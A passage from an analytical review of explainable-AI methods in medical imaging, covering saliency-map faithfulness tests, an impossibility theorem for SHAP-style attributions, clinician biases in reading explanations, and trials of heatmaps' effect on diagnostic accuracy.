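The same caution applies to the best-known comparison with radiologists, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), which tested seven methods on ten common findings, including lung lesions and fluid around the lung. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reported that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did best, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*,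 a glaucoma study that reviewed the results. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. This is partly because its grid is too coarse to trace a small nodule, however faithfully the map reflects what the model used. Grad-CAM also tended to locate disease less accurately when the model was less confident.

Locating a lesion with a heatmap is even harder in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist with five years' experience rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and none pointed accurately to its core.

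### Deleting what the map highlights

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove parts of the image and run the model again. In the deletion test, the researcher blanks out the most highlighted part first, then the next, and records the score each time. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first, so the score should rise quickly. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, a survey, give one formula for both, the average score over the $L$ steps:

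$$\text{Score}=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps. In the toy network, suppose that blanking a quarter of the image sets the matching cells to zero. The score starts at 1.5. Deleting the quarters in the order of the Grad-CAM map lowers it to 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, which average about 0.19. Deleting them in the opposite order gives 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 0, which average about 0.94. A lower average is better, and calculating it doesn't require an expert to mark where the disease is.

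A radiograph with a black square on it is unlike anything the network was trained on, so a drop in the score may be due to the missing evidence or to the strange square. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They trained a classifier to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested seven saliency methods on it with 116 scans. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others (its "attention"). They could therefore remove a patch either by painting it black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or by leaving the image unchanged and excluding the patch from the attention calculation.

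The table gives the average confidence during deletion for three of the methods and for a random order. Lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Cut from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

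With black patches, every method looked about as good as choosing patches at random, so that test alone would have suggested that the maps were worthless. When the patches were instead cut from the attention calculation, removing them in Grad-CAM's order lowered the model's confidence much more than removing them in a random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider the attention version more reliable because they think the black patches made the images so unnatural that they hid the differences. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in every version, although its designers meant it to be more faithful.

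Which method came first also depended on the details of the test. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the flow of attention through the network, was slightly ahead when only the first 30% of the deletion counted, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion. Part of both methods' advantage came from making maps for a specific diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses and included negative contributions, its deletion figure rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order.

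The study covers only one task and one model, and the model classified just 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that its accuracy shouldn't matter, because an explanation ought to be faithful to a bad model too. That seems right, though the methods may rank differently on a more accurate model.

Others have tried to avoid the problem of unnatural images by retraining the model. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and others that removes the most highlighted features, retrains the model on the altered images and measures how much its performance drops. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking of features. But retraining produces a new model, so this test measures how informative the features are for the task at least as much as how the original model used them.

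Even a perfect deletion score would not distinguish between the three networks described in the previous section, because blanking the patch removes the opacity, the vessel and the wire together and lowers every network's output score. Deletion tests can show that a map correctly marks where the influence came from, which weakens the first step of the critics' argument but not the second.

### When two methods disagree

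Faithfulness is hard to test, and the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues suggests that comparing methods is a poor substitute. In the malignant case they display, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, yet their deletion figures differed substantially. Two maps can agree because the lesion is so conspicuous that any method would pick it out. Where there was no lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps but did about equally well on the tests.

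Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Suppose a model's risk score rises as a patient's oxygen saturation falls from 96% to 90%, and stays flat below that. For a patient at 85%, the plain gradient is zero, because a slightly higher or lower reading wouldn't change the score. SHAP attributes a large share of the score to oxygen, because the score is far above the average patient's. A doctor shown only one of these results, without an explanation of what it measured, could easily mistake it for the other.

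Integrated Gradients can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, depending on the blank image chosen as its starting point, or baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this choice changed how well the method performed. They see no way to know the right baseline in advance without considerable knowledge of the data and the model.

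### A theorem about SHAP and its relatives

Bilodeau and colleagues' main result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a patient and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and designers usually present them as strengths.

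An invented blood marker shows how such a method can mislead. The patient's value is 5, and in the baseline population half the people have 0 and half have 10. Two models give these risk scores, with straight lines between the points:

| Marker value | 0 | 4 | 5 (the patient) | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model U | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both models give the patient a score of 0.5 and the baseline population an average of 0.1, so SHAP gives the marker +0.4 in both. A doctor might infer from this that lowering the marker a little would lower the score, which is true of Model U but not of Model D. Changing the scores at marker values 0 and 10 to 0.5 would reduce the attribution to zero, even though the scores near the patient's marker value would stay the same.

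The theorem generalizes this. Take any patient, any feature and any two rival accounts of how the model behaves when that feature changes slightly, for instance "the output ignores this pixel of the watermark" and "the output depends on it". Someone has to decide between them from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first account and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model that fits. Then

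$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within a small range around the patient's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that range, as it does when the baseline is a black image. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave either way near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere, so that their attributions match. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

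The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a network trained on real patients might be much better behaved than the pairs of models in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, though none with clinical data. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three sets of small images, then used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was near guessing on the images, but those tests were about single pixels, and a radiologist would want to know about regions.

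People in medicine do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem puts in doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others took a near-zero Shapley value as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival comparison, but such a value doesn't establish this by itself.

The theorem as it stands doesn't apply to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses no baseline, and its map need not add up to the score because it discards negative cells. But falling outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that Grad-CAM is reliable.

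Bilodeau and colleagues' result requires models that can represent complicated functions, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that standard attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which suggests scoring related features, such as a set of vital signs, together instead of dividing the credit among them.

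Another simple way to find out how a model reacts to a change is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. A developer could do these runs overnight, but a clinician with a patient waiting would need software that did them automatically and reported the answer.

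### How far the replies reach

Defenders of heatmaps can point to Grad-CAM, the usual method for medical images, whose maps changed in both studies when the model's weights were randomized. This counters the suspicion that medical heatmaps in general just trace edges. But Grad-CAM still locates small lesions poorly, and its result doesn't weaken the theorem, which is about other methods.

Another defence of heatmaps, that users learn the failure modes of any instrument, holds only for some failures. Radiologists know that metal implants produce streaks on CT scans and don't mistake them for disease. They can likewise learn that a Grad-CAM patch is coarse, that it is least reliable for small findings and that its border means little. But a streak from an implant is visible, whereas a map that doesn't depend on the model looks just like one that does, so no amount of practice at the screen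 would teach anyone to tell them apart. Training users also requires known failure rates, and the breast MRI study shows that how good a method appears can depend on the shade of a patch.

A false model can still support predictions, as Holm's comparison with the ideal gas law suggests. This is a good answer to Rudin's complaint that an explanation must be wrong somewhere. It also sets a testable standard, that someone who has the explanation can predict what the AI model will do. Grad-CAM partly met this standard in the breast MRI study, where its maps predicted much better than chance which patches the classifier's confidence depended on. SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly failed to meet it in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, at least for small changes to one feature. Researchers therefore have to test whether an explanation is useful in this sense for each method and each kind of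 prediction.

### Reasons in words

The same question applies to the reasons that language models write. Suppose a model reads a patient's record, suggests tuberculosis, and cites a cavity in the upper lobe of the lung. The reason is medically sound, but the model may have suggested tuberculosis because the record mentioned a referral from a tuberculosis clinic. A reason written after the diagnosis can't have contributed to it. Even if the model writes the reason first, the diagnosis may still depend on the referral, which the text leaves out.

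The deletion test also works for written rationales. If removing the referral from the record changes the model's diagnosis, a rationale that never mentioned the referral was at best incomplete. If removing the cavity leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the cavity wasn't necessary for it. Text has an advantage here because a record missing one sentence still looks ordinary, unlike a scan with a black square on it. Its disadvantage is that a model that has learned from a great deal of medical writing will tend to give the reasons a doctor would give, so its rationales are likely to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

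A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, first estimates the values of human-defined concepts, such as opacity or effusion, and then computes the diagnosis from those values. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a physician can change the value for effusion and see whether the diagnosis changes. They also cite Margeloiu and others, who found that such models can exploit shortcuts in the data and ignore the concepts as people defined them. A high value for "opacity" therefore doesn't prove that the network has detected an opacity.

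## Do clinicians read their own assumptions into explanations?

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which labels its concepts with words such as "opacity", a heatmap has no words. The third step of the critics' argument is that clinicians supply their own, and that claim needs evidence from clinicians.

### From a coloured patch to a medical finding

In a passage quoted in Communications of the ACM, Ghassemi and her co-authors list what might lead a pneumonia heatmap to highlight part of one lung: an airspace opacity, the shape of the heart border or the left pulmonary artery, or "an inhuman feature", such as a texture related more to how the machine took the image than to the disease.

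A single pixel in that patch is only a shade of grey, and the same shade can occur in a rib, a blood vessel or an infected lung. Medical concepts such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) apply to patterns of many pixels. A radiologist can recognize consolidation in the patch using her ordinary skills, but she is guessing if she assumes that the network recognized it too. If that guess makes her more confident in the diagnosis, she has counted her own reading twice. Expertise does not obviously prevent this, since a good radiologist can find something to recognize in almost any part of a lung.

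### Images and records

Cinà and colleagues think clinicians read their own assumptions into explanations mainly when the data are images, because features in a health record, such as glucose, already have names. A clinician can compare an explanation of health record data with everything else she knows about the patient, much as she would weigh a CT scan that suggests an infection against blood tests that don't. If the explanation shows that the model gave no weight to a laboratory result that worries her, she may distrust the prediction.

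When an explanation names the feature a model used, clinicians don't have to guess what it was, but they still have to guess why it affected the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death and the explanation lists a glucose of 14 mmol/L as the main reason. The clinician thinks of diabetes, or of the stress of a severe illness. But if most of the high readings in the training data came from intensive care, the model may be using glucose as a sign of which ward the patient is on. The explanation would list glucose in either case, so the clinician has supplied the reason it matters.

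The critique applies most strongly where the features have no names, and it still applies, but less strongly, where they do. This distinction also doesn't quite match the one between images and other data. One sample of a heart-sound recording means no more by itself than one pixel, while software can turn a radiograph into named measurements, such as the width of the heart.

### What people infer from an explanation

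Researchers could test the claim directly by using networks when they already know what each network relies on, such as an opacity in one and a monitor wire in another. They would show clinicians the maps, ask what each network had responded to, and count the wrong answers. This test would not show how the clinicians would then treat patients. Gajos and Glassman, who studied explanations outside medicine, found that results on artificial tasks, such as predicting an AI's decision from its explanation, did not predict results on real decision tasks. Most available studies measure something else, usually trust.

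One line of evidence concerns explanations with no content. In a well-known experiment by Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her or him go first. For a small request, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% when it was "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with software. Theirs was not a clinical study. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got empty ones, for instance that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Each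 group had ten people:

| Number out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the middle row, which is the most relevant here, eight people felt that they had understood the algorithm after reading sentences that told them nothing about it, so their sense of understanding must have come from somewhere else. But the groups are very small, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the results statistically. If the empty sentences had made no difference, all four salad choosers in the first two groups would still have ended up in the same group about 9% of the time. The sentences also weren't entirely empty, because one was a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result,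 and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result.

A survey by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, is closer to clinical practice. Of the 33 people surveyed, whom Wagner and Schlippe describe as physicians, 15% were medical students and 12% specialized in radiology. The participants judged AI diagnoses of chest X-rays without an explanation and with eight kinds of explanation, including a heatmap, a box around the suspected disease, a written report and a chatbot. For each kind, they saw one correct and one wrong diagnosis. Across all the methods, 50% trusted the wrong diagnoses.

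The paper gives no separate figure for wrong diagnoses without an explanation, and if half the participants would have trusted those too, the explanations did no harm. Participants made the most false diagnoses with the heatmap, but this doesn't clearly support the critics. Participants also found the heatmap hard to understand, so it did not obviously reassure them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its understandability 2.73, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 3.67 for the box. The heatmap may have confused them, or the X-rays shown with it may have been harder.

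The survey also illustrates how a written explanation can let a careful reader catch a contradiction that a coloured patch in the same part of the lung would not show. One of its sample screens gives the diagnosis as atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but the report underneath mentions a small pneumothorax and calls the lungs otherwise clear.

Think-aloud studies, in which people talk through their reasoning as they work, should be better at showing when a reader is guessing. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) used this method with senior medical students who diagnosed heart sounds with an AI's help. The students trusted diagrams of the murmur more than saliency maps. One said that a saliency map drawn on a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in the sound, didn't increase their trust because they couldn't read spectrograms.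 Another said of a simpler map, which only highlighted moments in time, "I can understand this without having to think". That comment might well come from a student who was filling in the model's reasons or from one who had correctly understood which moments mattered. The students also agreed with the AI in 36 of 40 cases before they saw any explanation, so the explanations had little opportunity to change their minds.

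Larger reviews of the clinical literature report misplaced confidence but not its cause. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, the explanations or displays improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding to the mental workload or leading people to infer more certainty than the AI warranted. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) also found that explanations with correct content misled people into agreeing with a wrong AI. This resembles what the critics describe, but a clinician can infer too much certainty without forming any view of which feature the model used.

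### Clinicians who reject the map

Some clinicians are much harder to reassure. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, trained a network to recognize a group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI scans. It achieved an AUROC of 0.997 on their own data. They showed five of its heatmaps to seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, all of whom had used AI tools before. The radiologists complained that the maps were "very broad and generic", that colour extended outside the relevant anatomy, and that they had expected the red areas to be more symmetrical. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

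These radiologists did not invent a good reason for the maps they saw, so clinicians don't always read their own assumptions into explanations. But most of these maps looked wrong, and the critics' argument is about maps that look plausible, such as a patch over a hazy area that the clinician had already noticed. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the same radiologists would have responded to a convincing map from a bad model.

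It does show how far they judged the model by its map. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which they blurred the most highlighted parts of each image first and compared the effect with blurring the least highlighted parts first. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference was 0.002. On average, then, the highlighted areas mattered no more to the network than the rest of the image. The radiologists were right to reject the maps, but maps so loosely connected to the model were poor evidence against the model too. (There may have been other good reasons for caution, since the accuracy figure came from the same small collection of scans that the team used for training.)

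Whether a map looks right also depends on who is looking. The radiologists outlined the diseased areas themselves, and the team calculated how much of each map's weight fell inside each outline. For one of the five maps, the share was 84% for one radiologist and zero for another, so the first could have taken the map as agreement and the second as an obvious error. Some radiologists also seemed to read their own reasoning into the maps. They praised maps for picking out the healthier part of the muscle, and so helping them recognize the diseased part. That is a sensible medical purpose, but nothing in the deletion results suggests that the network worked that way.

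Seven people is a small sample, and a systematic review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Across the reviewed studies, heatmaps and similar explanations more often improved clinicians' perceptions, which differs from these radiologists' reactions. The effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear.

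Explanations can also make people trust a model too little. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment outside medicine in which people used an image classifier and could observe how often it was right. They still underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Confirmation bias could produce the same error in a hospital. Suppose a network correctly detects pneumonia at the base of a lung, but the map's grid is so coarse that its brightest cell extends into the abdomen. A clinician who already doubted the diagnosis may dismiss the correct output because of the misplaced colour, while one who already suspected pneumonia may not notice the error in the map.

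None of these studies asked clinicians what they thought a model had used and checked their answers against what it had actually used. The critics' claim that clinicians read their own assumptions into explanations is therefore a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, but there is no estimate of how often this happens. There is better evidence for the broader claim that people judge a model by how sensible its explanation looks, and that this can make them trust it too much or too little. Researchers often encourage this habit. According to *The XAI alignment problem* (2023), plausibility is the most common measure people use to assess explanations.

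### Could training solve the problem?

Cinà and colleagues accept that confirmation bias affects people who use explanations, but they don't think this is enough reason to give up on explanations. Many researchers misunderstand and misuse p-values, and that isn't a good argument for abandoning significance tests either. They think training people is the better remedy, and medicine is well placed to do this because European regulation and international standards already cover training for medical device users.

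The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the critics. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. People often misread it as the probability that there is no real effect. A statistics course can correct this mistake, but it can't teach people to calculate the second probability from the p-value alone, because that probability also depends on how likely the effect was before the study. Similarly, a course on heatmaps could teach a clinician not to assume that the network responded to the opacity, but it couldn't teach her to tell from the map whether it did, because a network that relied on the wire could have produced the same map.

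A p-value also has a definite use when people read it correctly. If there is no effect and the test's assumptions hold, it falls below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. Nobody has established a comparable error rate for heatmaps in general, so even a well-trained reader has less basis for relying on one.

The few relevant studies fit this view. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, found only two that examined AI expertise. In a realistic bug-finding task, AI experts relied on the maps more than less experienced people did. In a simple classification task, they benefited no more than laypeople, and the review concludes that expertise can't make a map more useful when the map lacks information the task needs. However, Strong and colleagues report that studies with targeted training on AI tools, explanation formats and uncertainty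 found better diagnostic performance and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices such as resident doctors.

Training could also teach clinicians things the map doesn't show. Suppose a hospital collects 100 flagged radiographs in which the patch covers both an opacity and a monitor wire. Technicians edit out the wire and run the model again, and in 30 cases the score falls below the threshold. A clinician who learned this would have good reason to be careful whenever the patch covered a wire. She still wouldn't know whether her own patient's score would fall below the threshold without the wire, and the hospital would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor retrained the network.

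## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate, and do they help when the AI is wrong?

A heatmap that makes clinicians more confident affects patients only if it also changes the clinicians' decisions. A direct test would give one group of clinicians the AI's output and another group the same output with an explanation, then check both groups' answers against the true diagnoses. Most studies make a different comparison. Strong and colleagues found 87 that compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, and 76 of them reported positive results. But the AI's answers could have produced all of that benefit without any explanation.

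Researchers also need to score the answers separately for right and wrong outputs. In this invented example, an AI system reads the scans of 100 patients and is right about 90 of them:

| Correct diagnoses by clinicians | AI output alone | AI output and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 patients for whom the AI is right | 72 | 81 |
| 10 patients for whom the AI is wrong | 6 | 3 |
| All 100 patients | 78 | 84 |

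The heatmap raises the total from 78 to 84, so it would look helpful in a study that reported only the total. But clinicians now catch three of the AI's ten errors instead of six. They have become more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it is right, which raises the total because the AI is usually right.

It might not pay off at another hospital. If the AI is wrong about 40 patients in 100 there, and clinicians respond to it in the same way, the heatmap lowers the total from 72 to 66. In general, suppose that the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and that the explanation adds $g$ percentage points to clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right and takes away $l$ points when it is wrong. The overall change is

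$$(1-e)\,g-e\,l.$$

In the example, $g$ is 10 and $l$ is 30, so the heatmap does more harm than good once the AI is wrong in over a quarter of cases.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

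The team first gave the clinicians two vignettes without AI to measure their baseline accuracy, which was 73.0%. The clinicians then saw six vignettes with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heatmaps as well. The table shows the change in accuracy from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

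| | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so they coloured the bones rather than the lungs. Clinicians could have taken this as a warning, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Ordinary heatmaps may not contain such warnings.

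With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have slightly reduced accuracy, had no effect, or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased models. The trial rules out only the possibility that they restored all of the lost accuracy. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 1.5 points more accurate, which could also be due to chance. The choice of model affected accuracy several times as much as the addition of heatmaps.

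This trial is evidence against the claim that explanations let clinicians catch errors, but it doesn't clearly show false reassurance, although people often cite it in support of the critics. The critics argue that a plausible map makes a wrong output more convincing. The maps in this trial were implausible, and clinicians who saw them still followed the predictions, but no more often than clinicians who had no map. Perhaps they paid little attention to the maps or didn't know how to read them. Sarah Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

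The two rows of the table correspond only roughly to right and wrong outputs, because a "standard" model is sometimes wrong and a biased one is sometimes right. Half of the predictions came from biased models, which is also unusual. Clinicians who had just seen a few absurd heatmaps may have become wary of the good ones.

### Radiologists looking for lung lesions

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists to decide whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed a lung lesion. Seven of the radiographs did. All the radiologists saw an AI score from 0 to 100. They were told that a score below 90 meant the AI suspected a lesion, and that the AI could make mistakes. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to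 the score.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lesions that a radiologist finds and the share of lesion-free images that the radiologist clears. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the 4.7-point gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The figures in the table imply that radiologists without the heatmap saw lesions in about 14 of the 43 lesion-free images, and those with it in about 10. This reduction is useful because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan. The heatmap didn't slow the radiologists down, as both groups took a little over ten seconds per image.

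The last two rows of the table show the pattern from the invented example. The AI by itself found 71.4% of the lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, which means that it found five of the seven lesions and cleared 40 of the 43 other images. It was therefore right about 45 images and wrong about five. With $e=0.1$, $g=9.7$ and $l=6.9$, the formula gives a gain of 8 points in ordinary accuracy, from about 71% to 79%. (The gain in balanced accuracy is smaller because that measure gives the seven images with lesions as much weight as the other 43.)

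So the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's errors. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this is true only of their other experiment, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected pictures of circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. Hatherley and colleagues quote the sentence from the discussion as evidence that heatmaps help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones.

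However, the radiologists' result on wrong outputs isn't strong evidence of harm. It rests on five images, and the difference amounts to about a third of an image per radiologist. The radiologists also didn't miss more lesions overall.

The two experiments also used different kinds of map. The factory maps marked where a product differed from a faultless one. The workers had a picture of a faultless board beside them, so when a map marked an empty socket, they could see for themselves that a component was missing. People recruited online who had no experience of the job gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy from the same maps, close to the workers' 7.7. The radiologists' maps showed which regions influenced a classifier, and the radiologists had no picture of the same patient's chest without a lesion. Senoner and colleagues got similar maps when they tried two other algorithms on the radiographs,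 so the choice of algorithm probably didn't determine the result.

The study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the radiologists with heatmaps did better than they would have on their own, or whether seeing only the AI's score made the others do worse.

### Neurosurgeons, geneticists and radiographers

Other studies have found little or no benefit from adding a map. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Jin and others in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time by themselves, 87.7% after then seeing the AI's prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a heatmap. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the saliency maps of many slightly noisy copies of the scan. The final 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant, and part of it may have come from looking at the scan again.

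Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were changes for the worse, but the explanation can't have changed many decisions. If every neurosurgeon read every scan and each change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the net gain was about seven correct answers out of 875. About 13 changes for the better and 6 for the worse would produce that gain. The heatmap made no difference to the answer in nearly all the readings.

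Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, reported results separately for right and wrong AI outputs. They asked 31 medical geneticists to decide from photographs of 18 faces which of five genetic syndromes each person had, if any. The team chose the photographs so that the AI classified two-thirds of them correctly. The geneticists first answered without help and then saw the AI's probabilities. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw a saliency map and a score for how much regions such as the eyes and mouth had contributed to the AI's output.

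When the AI was right, its probabilities raised the geneticists' accuracy by 19.0 points in the group without explanations and 14.6 points in the group with them. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.3 points without explanations and 20.5 points with them. The explanations therefore didn't noticeably change how much the AI's errors lowered accuracy.

The geneticists' confidence tracked the AI's accuracy more closely with explanations, which the critics wouldn't predict. On a five-point scale, when the AI was right, confidence rose by 0.41 with explanations and 0.30 without them. When the AI was wrong, it fell by 0.15 with explanations and 0.06 without them. These are small differences between small groups. If they are real, the explanations gave the geneticists some sense of when to doubt the AI, but not enough to change their answers.

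Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the heatmap from the prediction in another way, by showing the heatmap first. In their study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in radiographs of arms and hands, first without help, then after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's prediction. The AI had done well on images from the same collection as its training data, but it was right about only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, which came from a different hospital.

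| Average accuracy | No AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, all of the improvement in accuracy came from the verdict. When it was wrong, most of the decline had happened by the time participants had seen the heatmap, though that decline could be due to chance. The heatmap's clearest effect was on examinations that contained an abnormality, where it significantly lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6% before the verdict raised it again. Perhaps participants had seen a fracture but dismissed it when the heatmap highlighted a different area.

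The conditions were far from clinical, since participants used their own devices and 43% viewed the radiographs on a phone. Their accuracy without help was also close to chance, so the figures are a poor guide to how clinicians would respond in a reporting room. The study is more useful for showing that a heatmap can affect a diagnosis before the AI has given an answer.

### Opinions and decisions

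Clinicians often like explanations that don't improve their diagnoses. The review by Ud Din and colleagues, published in May 2026, sorted 51 studies of medical imaging by what they measured. This table includes only results from studies that used a dedicated measure, such as a rating scale or a count of correct diagnoses:

| What the study measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
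|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations seem to do almost as well for decisions as for trust, partly because the row for decisions mixes different comparisons. Jin's study counts as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. But 5.2 of those 6 points came from the AI's prediction, so the study is little evidence that the heatmap helped.

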